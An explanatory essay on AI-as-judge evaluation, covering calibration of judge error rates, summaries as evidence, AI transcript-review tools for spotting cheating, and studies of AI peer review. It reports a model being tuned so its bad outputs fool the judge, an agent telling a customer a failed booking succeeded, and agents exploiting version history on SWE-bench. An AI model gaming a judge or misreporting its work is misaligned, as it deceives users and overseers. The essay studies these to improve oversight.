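Suppose people label a sample of outputs and find that the judge passes 95% of the outputs that should pass (s = 0.95) and fails 80% of those that should fail (t = 0.80). If the model's true pass rate is 40%, the judge passes 0.95 × 0.40 of all outputs correctly and 0.20 × 0.60 wrongly. The reported pass rate is therefore 50%, and the correction gives (0.50 − 0.20) / 0.75, or 40%. The same judge would overrate any model with a true pass rate below 80% and underrate any model above that.

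A small false-pass rate inflates a score most when few outputs are good. In the Remote Labor Index, a false-pass rate of about 12% was enough to raise GPT-5.5's score from 6.25% to 17.9%, assuming the AI judge passed everything that people accepted.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* notes that most evaluators skip such a correction and either treat the judge's verdicts as true or use rougher fixes, such as combining several prompts. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested the correction on Chatbot Arena votes, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The raw win rates were noticeably wrong for all six models, and the correction brought the average error close to zero.

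The correction still works if the new model is better or worse than the one people labelled, as long as s and t stay the same. Optimisation can change them. Suppose the developer tunes the model to please the judge. Its true pass rate stays at 40%, but its bad outputs become more persuasive, and t falls from 0.80 to 0.60. The judge now reports

0.95 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 62%.

Applying the old calibration gives (0.62 − 0.20) / 0.75, or 56%. The model has not improved, but its raw score has risen by 12 points and its "corrected" score by 16, because the correction divides the false gain by 0.75.

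A judge's accuracy can also vary between models that nobody has tuned to please it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures a judge's quality by s + t − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, the results were as follows:

| Judge | Quality on Gemma 3 12B's answers | Quality on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers |
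|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

Gemma 3's mistakes in biology may be harder to spot, which would explain the weak result in the bottom row. The judge in that row was also a Gemma model, but Mistral Large had the same difficulty. On mathematics questions, the quality of each judge differed much less between the two models being judged.

A calibration from one model can therefore be badly wrong for another. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, applying the same calibration to both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Evaluators can guard against this by labelling some outputs from every model they compare, and by labelling new outputs after a developer has trained against the judge.

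### How much human labelling a judge can save

Labelling outputs from every model takes much of the labour that the judge was supposed to save. Suppose people label 100 good and 100 bad outputs to calibrate a judge with s = 0.95 and t = 0.80, and the judge then marks an unlimited number of further outputs. If the true pass rate is 40%, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% margin of error of about 6.7 points. If people instead labelled 200 random outputs without a judge, the margin would be 6.8 points.

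Lee and colleagues also work out when a calibrated judge beats human labels alone. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad outputs must be right at least 85% of the time. At 90%, it helps only if the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. Some of the shortfall may be because two people often disagree about which answer is better. GPT-4.1-mini met the condition on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

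Evaluators can do better by using the labels twice. If the 200 labelled outputs are a random sample from the model being tested, they measure its pass rate directly as well as the judge's errors. A method called prediction-powered inference combines both kinds of information. Dorner and colleagues prove that with n random labels, no unbiased method of this general kind can do better than

n / (1 − ρ²)

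labels would do without the judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. For the judge in this example, ρ² is 0.54, so 200 labels can do the work of about 435.

This judge agrees with people on 86% of the outputs, while the model succeeds on 40% of its tasks. A judge saves less human labeling when it is no better than the model. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge's agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the model's success rate, ρ² is at most one half. Using the judge is then worth at most doubling the number of human labels, however many outputs it marks.

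Judge B, from the example of raw agreement, shows why. It agrees with people 90% of the time about a model that succeeds 90% of the time. The judge makes as many mistakes as the model, so half of the outputs it fails are actually good. Its ρ² is 0.18, which means that 200 human labels combined with its verdicts give only as much precision as about 243 labels alone. Judge A passes everything, so using it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

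In experiments on MMLU and on the chatbot test MT-Bench, adding an AI judge never made the labels as useful as twice as many labels would be, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge express uncertainty instead of answering yes or no helped somewhat. The result is most discouraging for new frontier models, which people most want to evaluate and which are likely to be better than any available judge.

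The limit is looser when checking an output is easier than producing it. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, each label can count as up to four labels instead of two. *Agent-as-a-Judge* surveys judges that carry out explicit checks before giving a verdict. Such a judge could run a program or look up a cited source, and so catch mistakes it would have made doing the task itself.

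## AI-generated summaries as evidence

An AI judge can check a claim against its source only if it has the source. Often it gets a summary instead, because the full paper, report or transcript is too long or too expensive to process. In that case, somebody first condenses the source, and a person or a model then judges the condensed version.

It matters who writes the summary. The PatchTest group could ask an outside model to reduce each agent's transcript to a page. The verdict doesn't affect that model, but it may leave out details that matter. The group could instead use the agent's own closing account of its work, but training may have rewarded the agent for writing messages that graders like. Researchers usually write a paper's abstract to interest human readers, and an AI may now score the paper from the abstract alone.

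### What a summary can pass on

Let Q be the quality of the source, S the summary and V the verdict. If the judge has nothing but the summary to go on, information theory gives

I(Q; V) ≤ I(Q; S),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. So the verdict can't carry more information about the source's quality than the summary does. To see why, imagine a sound report and a flawed one that happen to produce the same summary. However capable the judge is, it has no way to tell them apart.

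A judge may know something that is not in the summary, such as that a journal has retracted the paper. The limit then applies to the summary and that knowledge together. Models seem to use less outside knowledge than one might hope. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, cite tests in which ChatGPT wrote quality reports on retracted articles without mentioning the retraction or the problems behind it. Other models mostly failed to recognise high-profile retracted articles from their titles and abstracts.

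People who read summaries instead of full reports can miss many more flaws. Suppose 200 reports each contain a serious flaw, and someone who reads them in full catches 70% of the flaws. That reader catches 140 flawed reports and passes 60. Now suppose the reader sees only AI-generated summaries, and 40% of them keep some trace of the flaw. If the reader notices 70% of these traces, they catch 56 flawed reports and pass 144. Even a reader who noticed every trace would pass 120, because the summaries of those reports omit the flaw entirely.

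So far, nobody has tried to optimise the summaries. But once authors learn that the verdict depends on the summary, they may put awkward details where the summariser tends to skip them. If a trace survived in only 10% of cases, the reader would catch 14 of the 200 and pass 186. The summaries would look better without any improvement in the research.

### When a summary helps the reader

A reader with limited time may still catch more flawed reports by reading summaries. Suppose a full report takes two hours to read, a summary takes six minutes, and the reader has 100 hours. They can read 50 full reports, of which about ten are flawed, and catch seven of those, or read all 1,000 summaries and catch 56 flawed reports.

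This doesn't contradict the limit on information, which concerns what a text contains rather than how much of it a reader takes in. People skim long documents, and Kousha and Thelwall cite evidence that language models use long texts unevenly and may overlook what is in the middle. A good summary helps both by putting the important evidence where they will see it.

For a single report, the summary is better than the full text if the chance that it keeps the evidence of a flaw, multiplied by the chance that the reader notices that evidence in the summary, exceeds the chance that the reader would notice the flaw in the full text. If a summary has a 40% chance of keeping the evidence, it can help only readers who would find fewer than 40% of the flaws in the full text. The evaluator also has to know which kind of detail the verdict depends on, because a summary that states a paper's topic correctly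 may omit the sentence that reveals a flawed control group.

### Judging search results from summaries

Search engine researchers use AI judges such as Umbrela to grade the relevance of documents. *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues, 2025) compares the grades AI judges give when they read full documents with those they give when they read summaries. GPT-4o summarised documents from three test collections in at most about 80 or 120 tokens. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B then graded each document's relevance to a query from 0 (irrelevant) to 3, using either the full document or one of the summaries. Trained human assessors had already graded the full documents. For two of the collections, DL-19 and DL-20, the researchers also had the results of 37 and 59 search systems, so they could check whether the grades ranked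 the systems correctly.

On the main measure of search quality, the ranking of search systems hardly depended on whether the judge read summaries or full documents. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two orders are identical, measured how closely each ranking matched the one based on human grades. With GPT-4o as the judge, τ was between 0.91 and 0.94 for summaries and between 0.89 and 0.94 for full documents. A separate statistic that gives more weight to the top of the ranking was less favourable to summaries. On DL-20 it fell from 0.79 with full documents to about 0.70 with summaries, although on a second measure of search quality the summaries did better at the top too.

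The individual grades moved more. This table gives the share of documents that each judge called irrelevant:

| Judge and collection | Full document | 120-token summary | 80-token summary | Human assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, DL-20 | 56.7% | 59.8% | 60.6% | 68.3% |
| GPT-4o, RAG-24 | 21.1% | 26.2% | 26.1% | 37.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DL-20 | 54.0% | 62.7% | 30.0% | 68.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RAG-24 | 21.0% | 35.9% | 13.3% | 37.3% |

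GPT-4o rated full documents too generously, and its ratings were slightly closer to the human assessors' when it read summaries instead. Llama's results were erratic. Shortening the summaries by 40 tokens cut the share of documents it judged irrelevant by more than half in both collections. An evaluator who changed the summary length between two rounds of a benchmark could easily mistake this shift for a change in the search engines.

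Mohtadi and colleagues conclude that summaries are a faithful and cheaper alternative to full documents. Their evidence for stable rankings is limited, however, because it comes from DL-19 and DL-20, whose passages were already short. Summarising them to 80 tokens reduced the judge's total input by only about 3% and 7%. Summarising the longer documents in RAG-24 reduced the input by 42% and the cost of judging from about $35 to $23, but the results of the competing search systems were not yet public. The study therefore does not show whether rankings stay stable under heavy compression. The saving is also smaller than it looks, because a model must first read every document in full to summarise it. Summarising saves money mainly when several judges reuse the summaries.

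Relevance is also easy to preserve, since a summary of a document about tax law will itself be about tax law. The soundness of a paper can depend on one clause in its methods section, which a summary may omit, so these results provide little evidence about judging research from summaries.

### Claims that grow in the summary

A summary can sound more confident than its source, as well as omit details. Suppose a trial finds that a drug reduced pain in 60 patients over eight weeks, and a summary shortens this to "the drug reduces pain". Leaving out the patients and the period, and switching to the present tense, turns a finding about 60 people into a claim about everyone.

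*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared nearly 5,000 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. Most of the models generalised more broadly than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by people.

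Newer models tended to do worse than older ones. One possible reason is that developers train models on people's preferences, and people prefer clear, confident answers. All ten models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may have quite different rates.

When a judge uses a summary to assess quality, stating a conclusion as established fact is worse than omitting a limitation. If the summary only fails to mention that the sample was small, a careful judge may still ask about the sample, but the judge has less reason to ask when the conclusion reads as established.

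Some of the excess confidence is already in the abstracts that researchers write. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, to rate how strongly each part of articles from eight journals stated the main result, on a scale from 1 to 10. The discussion section had the lowest average in six of the journals. In the two humanities and social science journals, the sections differed little. Paywalls and copyright keep many full texts from AI systems, so a model may learn a finding only from the more confident version in the abstract.

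Thelwall did not compare the model's ratings with people's, reasoning that how a model reads the text is what matters here. That is reasonable, but the result then depends on a single model, and all eight journals belong to one publisher, MDPI. The model was also given the whole article each time. The study leaves open whether a model that sees only abstracts passes on too much certainty to its users.

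### Research scores from titles and abstracts

Thelwall, an information scientist at the University of Sheffield, has also done much of the work on scoring research from abstracts. His main test case is the Research Excellence Framework (REF), in which British experts rate research from 1* (nationally recognised) to 4* (world-leading). The 2021 round guided about £14 billion of funding.

*In which fields do ChatGPT 4o scores align better than citations* (Thelwall, 2025) tested ChatGPT 4o on 107,212 of the articles in that round. ChatGPT received each article's title and abstract, with instructions based on those for the human experts, and scored each article five times. The average scores had a rank correlation of 0.420 with the paper's measure of quality, compared with 0.223 for citation counts from early 2021. ChatGPT did better than these early citations in 26 of 34 fields, and better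 than longer-term citations in 21.

Thelwall's measure of quality was a proxy. The REF destroyed its scores for individual articles, so he used the average score of the department that submitted each one. An excellent article from an average department was therefore given an average score, and even a perfect scorer would fall well short of a correlation of 1. The true agreement with the experts may be higher than 0.420.

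It could also be lower, because departments' results are public and ChatGPT might have recognised where an article came from. *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?* (2024) notes that ChatGPT's reports never cited an institution's quality as evidence. This is weak reassurance, because a model's written reasons may omit some of what influenced its score.

The scores are useful only for ranking. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, explain that individual scores are usually wrong and that models strongly tend to give 3*. A committee would therefore learn very little about a paper from a single score.

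Full texts don't always give better results than abstracts. In a small test on 51 of Thelwall's own articles, which he had rated himself, scores from titles and abstracts had a correlation of 0.67 with his ratings, and scores from full texts had 0.60. An article includes its abstract, so an ideal model would do at least as well with the full text. It is quite possible that the difference is chance, with only 51 articles. If it isn't, the model failed to use the extra text well, and its scores were worse as a result.

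The opposite happened with submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference. Thelwall and Yaghi (2024), in *Evaluating the Predictive Capacity of ChatGPT for Academic Peer Review Outcomes*, averaged 30 ChatGPT predictions per paper. The correlation with reviewers' scores was 0.38 using titles and abstracts, and 0.46 when they included the full text. For F1000Research, a publishing platform, the correlation was 0.00 using abstracts and 0.09 using full texts. The best input evidently depends on the collection, and for some, neither predicts scores well.

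Models may also score a text higher because it is longer. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) reports that, in the health and life sciences, switching from abstracts to full texts generally raised scores and favoured some topics over others. The paper suggests that models can't follow complicated methods and treat a long description of them as a sign of quality. Full texts might also score higher because they help models understand complex research, but other studies had not found full-text scores to be more accurate.

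*In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?* points out that human experts may also rely on abstracts. If they do, some of the agreement between ChatGPT and the REF could arise because both accepted the claims in the same abstracts. That agreement would then not show that either had judged the research correctly.

### Writing abstracts for the model

At least one research evaluation system already uses AI-generated scores, according to *Research quality evaluation by AI in the era of large language models* (Thelwall, 2025). *Evaluating research quality with Large Language Models* describes a funder that uses language models to pick out apparently weak biomedical grant proposals, which human reviewers then consider for early rejection.

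Authors therefore have a reason to write for the model. Thelwall warns that they may oversell their work and write misleading abstracts. Journals might tolerate this if AI scores replaced the citation-based impact factors they now compete on, because inflated abstracts would help the journals too.

But in a second 2025 paper, *Responsible Uses of Large Language Models for Research Evaluation*, Thelwall doubts that such efforts would achieve much. Peer reviewers would object to unsupported claims, and an abstract that does well with one model may not do well with another, because the many models differ and keep changing. He expects the main harm to be authors' wasted time.

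Later studies make this look too optimistic. In their study of style, Kousha and Thelwall compared ChatGPT's scores with Thelwall's ratings of 500 articles in each of six health and life science fields. In clinical medicine, words per sentence in the abstract correlated at 0.306 with ChatGPT's scores and 0.150 with his. The pattern was similar for other signs of complexity, so ChatGPT may be rewarding abstracts that are harder to read.

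Their study of novelty claims covers 99,245 REF articles. An AI model searched the most common three-word phrases in the abstracts and picked out 810 that seemed to claim novelty. The two researchers checked these independently and kept the 282 that both considered clear, such as "the first attempt". About 17.5% of the abstracts contained at least one of these phrases. ChatGPT scored those abstracts 0.08 to 0.11 stars higher in all four of the REF's broad subject groups.

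A tenth of a star is small, but it could move an article past many others because most scores are close to 3*. In health and life sciences, the difference was mostly in originality (0.116, compared with 0.023 for significance and 0.002 for rigour).

One would expect that if the phrases influenced ChatGPT, but also if the claims of novelty were true, because a paper that reports the first evidence of something really is more original than most. Kousha and Thelwall acknowledge that their data can't separate the two explanations. Abstracts with novelty phrases did relatively better under ChatGPT than under departmental averages in 33 of 34 fields, but this doesn't settle the question either, because a department's average doesn't show which of its articles are original.

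An experiment can separate the effect of the wording from that of the research by changing only the wording. Kousha and Thelwall describe one by Kaneko (2026), in which software repeatedly paraphrased the abstracts of 640 manuscripts, using AI reviewers' scores as feedback and aiming to preserve the meaning. Ratings from three models rose, although the rest of each manuscript was unchanged. Those models had read the full papers, so giving a model the full text doesn't remove the influence of the abstract. Peer reviewers also can't easily object to a paraphrase that makes no new claim.

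Responding to claims of novelty is also different from recognising novelty. Kousha and Thelwall cite a small study by Machado (2026) of 139 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund. Human reviewers were more likely to fund proposals they considered novel, but ChatGPT-4o's choices showed no such preference.

### When the papers share an error

People may also ask an AI to summarise a whole field's conclusions. As with a panel of judges, the summary can be more reliable than any single paper if the papers' mistakes are independent. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) analyses the case where some authors adopt an AI's answer without doing independent work, so their papers all share the AI's errors.

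Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each careful paper is right 80% of the time. If the AI's answer is wrong, most papers in a large literature will still have the right answer as long as fewer than 37.5% of all papers are AI-written. Above that share, most papers will have the AI's wrong answer.

The paper relates this share to the cost of writing:

s = m(c_w + c_I) / (c_w + m·c_I).

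Here s is the share of AI-written papers, c_w the resources needed to write any paper, and c_I the resources needed for the independent work that only careful papers contain. One can read m as the fraction of the field's resources that goes into AI-written papers. Suppose m is 10%, and writing and independent work take 10 units each. The formula then gives a share of 18%, so most papers are careful ones. If AI reduces writing to 1 unit, the share rises to 55% even though m is still 10%, because careless authors only have to write, while careful authors still need 10 units for the independent work.

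A summariser that recognised AI-written papers could give them less weight. In this example, each one would have to count for less than about half as much as a careful paper. The model's assumption that errors in careful papers are independent is optimistic, since researchers in one field often share datasets and methods. On the other hand, a good summariser would look at the strength of the evidence instead of counting papers.

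### An agent's account of its own work

Agents often finish a task by describing what they did, and a fluent description can hide a failure. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) studied how often an AI judge credits such failures and whether a better rubric would help.

The researchers began with a generic rubric and a set of runs whose true outcomes they knew. The judge graded the runs, and the same model then rewrote the rubric after reviewing the runs it had misgraded and their correct verdicts. The researchers kept the version that agreed best with the true outcomes on a separate set of runs. The final rubric for τ-bench, the customer-service test, had five criteria, including whether the agent had fulfilled the request and whether its tools had returned errors.

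They then tested the judge on 62 new τ-bench runs. The agent had succeeded in 10 and failed in 52.

| Rubric | Failed runs passed | False-pass rate | Successful runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 9 of 52 | 17.3% | 2 of 10 |
| Generic with four graded examples | 17 of 52 | 32.7% | 3 of 10 |
| Rewritten | 6 of 52 | 11.5% | 2 of 10 |

The paper describes the rewritten rubric as over-crediting failures "roughly half as often", but false passes fell from nine to six, which is a drop of a third. A difference of three runs is also too small to rule out chance. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the rewritten rubric hardly helped, giving 22 false passes out of 47 failures instead of 23.

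Quinn and colleagues argue that the false-pass rate matters most, because a false pass can put a broken agent into use, while a false failure only leads to a retry. But a judge can easily lower this rate by failing nearly everything. A judge that failed every τ-bench run would have had a false-pass rate of zero and been right 84% of the time, more often than the actual judge was with any of the three rubrics. With the rewritten rubric, six of the eight runs the judge passed were failures, so a pass was poor evidence that the agent had done its job. The same small model, with 7 billion parameters, served as both agent and judge, and a stronger judge would probably do better.

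In one of the airline runs, the booking tool returned the error "payment amount does not add up", but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. The judge had the full record, including the error, yet passed the run with high confidence when it used the generic rubric. With the rewritten rubric, the judge marked the run as a failure. If the judge had received only the agent's closing message, no rubric could have helped it detect the failure, because the agent would have written much the same message after a successful booking.

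### AI tools that read transcripts

Evaluators can review the transcript with an AI tool, like the one CAISI used to look for cheating, instead of relying on the agent's account. Such a tool also condenses the transcript, by passing on only what looks suspicious, so evaluators have to test it.

CAISI reports that it began building its tool with deliberately "overzealous" reviewer models, because people can discard a false alarm but can't examine a case that was never flagged. One way to make a reviewer overzealous was to give it a simple rule, such as flagging every internet search or every success that differed from the expected solution. People then checked the flags, refined the instructions, and saved their verdicts for testing later versions of the tool.

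CAISI has several models review each transcript independently. During development, their disagreements showed which rules were unclear. In the finished system, combining their scores gives a graded measure of confidence and reduces the effect of any one model's occasional mistakes. Combining scores helps less if the models overlook the same things.

Giving the reviewers more information about the task also made a large difference. They had trouble telling from a transcript whether the agent had succeeded, so CAISI told them the outcome. In hacking challenges, they often mistook an intended solution for a shortcut, and became much more reliable once they had the official write-up. Examples of what to flag and what to leave alone also helped. Clearer rules in the agents' own prompts helped too, presumably because they gave the reviewers a definite standard.

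The tool also gives the message numbers of any suspected problem, so a reviewer can go straight to the original text. A reviewer given only a paragraph about the agent's behaviour would have to trust it or search the whole transcript.

Such a tool can save people a lot of reading, but it is hard to check how much cheating it misses. Suppose agents cheated in 50 of 10,000 runs, and the tool flags 45 of these along with 5% of the honest runs. People then have to read about 540 transcripts instead of 10,000. A random sample of 300 from the roughly 9,460 unflagged transcripts would most likely contain none of the five missed cases. Finding none would be only weak evidence that the tool had missed few, because a sample of that size could easily contain none even if the tool had missed 50.

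Evaluators could learn more by adding transcripts with known cheating to the set and counting how many the tool flags. This measures the tool's sensitivity directly, but only for the kinds of cheating they included.

### Checking against the source

The simplest way to restore the link is to cite a source passage for every important statement in a summary, as CAISI does with message numbers. Readers can then quickly check whether the passage supports the statement, but they can't detect omissions this way, because a missing limitation leaves no statement to check.

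To find omissions, somebody has to read a random sample of the full sources, including those that passed. In the example of 1,000 reports, someone who reads only the summaries and raises no false alarms passes 944 reports, of which 144 (15%) are flawed. Reading 100 of those 944 in full would uncover about 11 flaws, enough to show that the summaries omit many.

The same audit would be slow to reveal that authors had started writing for the summariser. If the share of summaries with a trace of the flaw fell from 40% to 10%, the share of flawed reports among those that passed would rise only from 15% to 19%, while the share of flaws caught by the reader of summaries would fall from 28% to 7%. So the auditors should also read failed reports in full, and track what share of all the flaws they find had already been caught from the summaries.

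Comparing verdicts based on summaries with verdicts based on full sources is also useful, but an AI swayed by a paper's abstract may give the same wrong score whether or not it reads the rest. At least some of the verdicts should therefore come from people with enough time and expertise to examine the methods.

The more a decision depends on the AI's verdict, the stricter the check has to be. The funder's triage, for example, uses an AI score only to choose which proposals people consider for early rejection, and the others go on to full peer review. An inflated abstract might get a weak proposal past the triage, but reviewers would still examine it before the funder paid for anything. A university that appointed staff based on AI scores from abstracts would have no such later review.

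An evaluator can often check the result of an agent's work instead of relying on the agent's summary. τ-bench compares the final state of an airline's or shop's database with the correct state, so an agent gets no credit for confirming a booking that failed. If such a test would be dangerous or too expensive, the evaluator can at least require the judge to cite the tool result that confirms each claimed action.

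All of these checks require someone to keep the sources. Teams that submit results to the SWE-bench leaderboard publish their transcripts. When someone discovered that agents could find solutions in a project's version history, others could use those transcripts to assess how much the loophole had affected the rankings.

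## AI reviews of scientific papers

A model that scores a paper from its abstract gives an editor one number. Other AI systems read the whole paper and write a review, as academics do for journals and conferences. A review has three main purposes: finding errors, advising the authors, and helping an editor decide whether to publish. A system can be good at finding errors but bad at helping the editor decide, so anyone who compares AI reviews with human ones has to choose what counts as a good review.

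### Four proxies for a good review

Researchers have mostly used one of four measures, and each can rise without any improvement in the reviewing.

| Proxy | What else can raise it |
|---|---|
| Resemblance to human reviews | Repeating the human reviewers' blind spots |
| Ratings by readers | Polished wording and a long list of comments |
| Share of known errors found | Flagging everything that might be wrong |
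| Agreement with the editor's decision | Sharing the tastes of the reviewers who shaped the decision |

Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Imitation* that much of the earlier work measured how closely AI reviews resemble human ones. Resemblance can be a poor guide to how well a system finds errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers and tested several systems, including two small models built for reviewing, one of them trained on about 79,000 conference reviews. Each of the two found fewer than 3% of the errors, even in machine learning papers, the field it was trained on. Their small size may be the main reason, but training on human reviews didn't make up for it.

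### The AAAI-26 trial

The largest trial so far took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review received one labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI review contained no score or recommendation and didn't replace a human reviewer.

The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could search the web for related work and run code to check the mathematics. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft for unsupported claims, and revised it. The organisers produced all the reviews in less than a day, for under $1 per paper, using credits donated by OpenAI.

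In a survey with 5,834 responses, people rated reviews on nine criteria, on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better on six. Their largest leads were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points that nobody had considered (0.61). They did worse on the other three. Respondents found them more likely to dwell on minor issues, make technical errors of their own and give unhelpful advice.

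Several features of the survey may have raised the AI reviews' ratings. The respondents were volunteers and knew which reviews came from the AI. Human reviewers also scored the papers, and authors probably resent criticism more when it comes with a low score. Authors gave about 65% of the responses on human reviews but only 29% of those on AI reviews, so the averages partly compare different groups of people.

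About 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful, and 20% did not. Among reviewers and senior committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, while 49% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper.

The most common complaint in the written comments was that the AI reviews were poor at judging novelty and significance. People also complained about nitpicking, excessive length, misread equations or tables, and a shallow grasp of the field. Some worried that authors would start writing for the AI, or that human reviewers would lose their skills.

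### The ICML 2026 experiment

ICML, another large AI conference, tested the effect of letting reviewers use language models. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes two policies. One banned language models entirely. The other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge a paper or draft the review. The organisers randomly assigned a subset of papers and reviewers to one of the policies.

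The policy made almost no difference to decisions. Acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%, and average scores differed by 0.01. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5–7% longer, and the committee members who oversaw the process rated them very slightly higher.

In an anonymous survey of 1,486 participants, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, compared with 91.5% who reported using one under the permissive policy. If those figures are right, the difference in policy changed whether about 69% of reviewers used a model, so the experiment would have understated any effect of using one by about a third. More reviewers may have broken the ban than admitted it, since an AI-text detector classed only 52.2% of the reviews under the ban as human-written. Such detectors often mistake AI-polished text for AI-written text, but polishing also broke the ban.

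The experiment provides little evidence about AI reviews, because even the permissive policy prohibited reviewers from asking a model for a paper's strengths and weaknesses, though 36.5% of reviewers under that policy admitted to at least one forbidden use. It does suggest that conferences can allow limited help without affecting which papers they accept, and that a ban is hard to enforce.

### Do AI reviews beat the best human ones?

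King and Worthington (2026) made a much stronger claim for AI reviews in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, which appeared in October 2026. They used papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to review drafts before journal submission. The service asks for comprehensive and constructive reviews, and 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated the quality of theirs as high or very high.

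*AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) compares AI reviews of 124 papers with 134 human reviews. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper using the same instructions as the human reviewers. GPT-5.5 then compared the AI and human reviews in pairs, without being told which was which, and preferred the AI review in every pair. Three former journal editors read ten of the pairs, unaware that one review in each came from a model, and chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments (87%).

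The standard error of that figure would be about 6 points if the thirty judgments were independent. But the editors judged only ten pairs, so it could be as high as 11 points. Even then, the editors' preference for the AI reviews is too strong to be explained by chance.

AI judges may favour AI text, so King and Worthington had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style and, in a separate test, compared only reviews of similar length. The AI reviews kept their lead in both tests. Because fluent reviews can hide errors, they also checked the reviews' claims against the papers. The AI reviews made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews and cited no invented sources.

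These checks make it unlikely that the AI reviews won on style alone. But the overall ranking was based only on the two reviews, not the paper. A judge who hasn't seen the paper can tell that a review is specific and well argued, but not whether it missed the one problem that makes the paper worthless. The accuracy check wouldn't necessarily catch this either, since a review can be free of errors and still miss the main flaw.

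*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) lists further criticisms of King and Worthington's paper, mostly based on its appendix. Nearly all the reviewed papers were quantitative or empirical, so the results provide little evidence about qualitative research. An AI generated the dimensions on which the judge compared the reviews, and nobody checked them against dimensions chosen by people. The editors were probably not experts in each paper's topic, so they may have lacked the background to compare the reviews properly. Erz also credits King and Worthington with many robustness checks and an honest discussion of the study's limits, and believes language models are excellent at reviewing papers.

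The comparison may also reward breadth. A model can comment on every table, while a human expert may spend most of a review on the argument that matters most. This is arguably fair for rapidPeer, which asks for comprehensive advice. But an editor deciding whether to accept a paper may prefer the expert's review.

King and Worthington did not measure whether authors' revisions improved the papers, or what would happen if all of science switched to AI reviews. Researchers could test the first by randomly giving authors either an AI or a human review and having experts compare the revised papers without knowing which kind of review each author got. The study is good evidence that readers prefer AI reviews as advice on empirical papers, but not that journals could make better decisions with them.

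### Two journals, opposite results

King and Worthington summarise two other comparisons from 2026 that used real journal submissions. In one, human reviewers of 119 articles in *BMJ Open* raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. In the other, two editors at a cardiology journal, who didn't know which reviews were AI-written, preferred the reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini to the human ones on five of seven criteria.

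The studies may disagree because they measured different things. Someone who catalogues the points in a review may notice that it is generic, while someone who rates the whole review may be more impressed by its clarity and structure. The models and medical fields also differed. Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok concluded from the first study that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight and critical judgment.

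The cardiology study also had a different main measure, agreement with the final editorial decision. In *AI as a peer reviewer*, Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026) consider this agreement to be what ultimately matters, and they chose 20 accepted and 20 rejected manuscripts to test it. The measure favours the 77 human reviews, because the editors had presumably read them before deciding. If a human reviewer persuaded an editor to reject a sound paper, the reviewer would be scored as right and an AI that recognised the paper's quality as wrong.

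### Papers with planted errors

Testing reviewers with planted errors avoids this circularity, because the researchers know which errors they added. Early results were poor for AI and people alike. *Exploring ChatGPT's abilities in medical article writing and peer review* (Kadi and Aslaner, 2024) reports that ChatGPT missed major inconsistencies in short medical articles in tests from early 2023. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw.

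In October 2026, Teo and colleagues published a test with 1,164 contradictions planted in 257 AI conference papers. A model mapped how the statements in each paper supported its main claims, then altered one statement per copy of the paper, at different distances from those claims. The best system, which Teo and colleagues built, reads each paper three times before writing a review. It found more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims in at least one of four attempts, about four times as many as the next best system. Part of this lead came from its use of a Claude model instead of the OpenAI models that the other systems used. All the systems found fewer of the contradictions further from the main claims.

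An AI judge decided whether each review had found the contradiction. On a sample, it recognised 86.8% of correct detections and almost never credited a review of an unaltered paper. Correcting for these errors as described earlier would raise a measured detection rate of 70% to about 81%.

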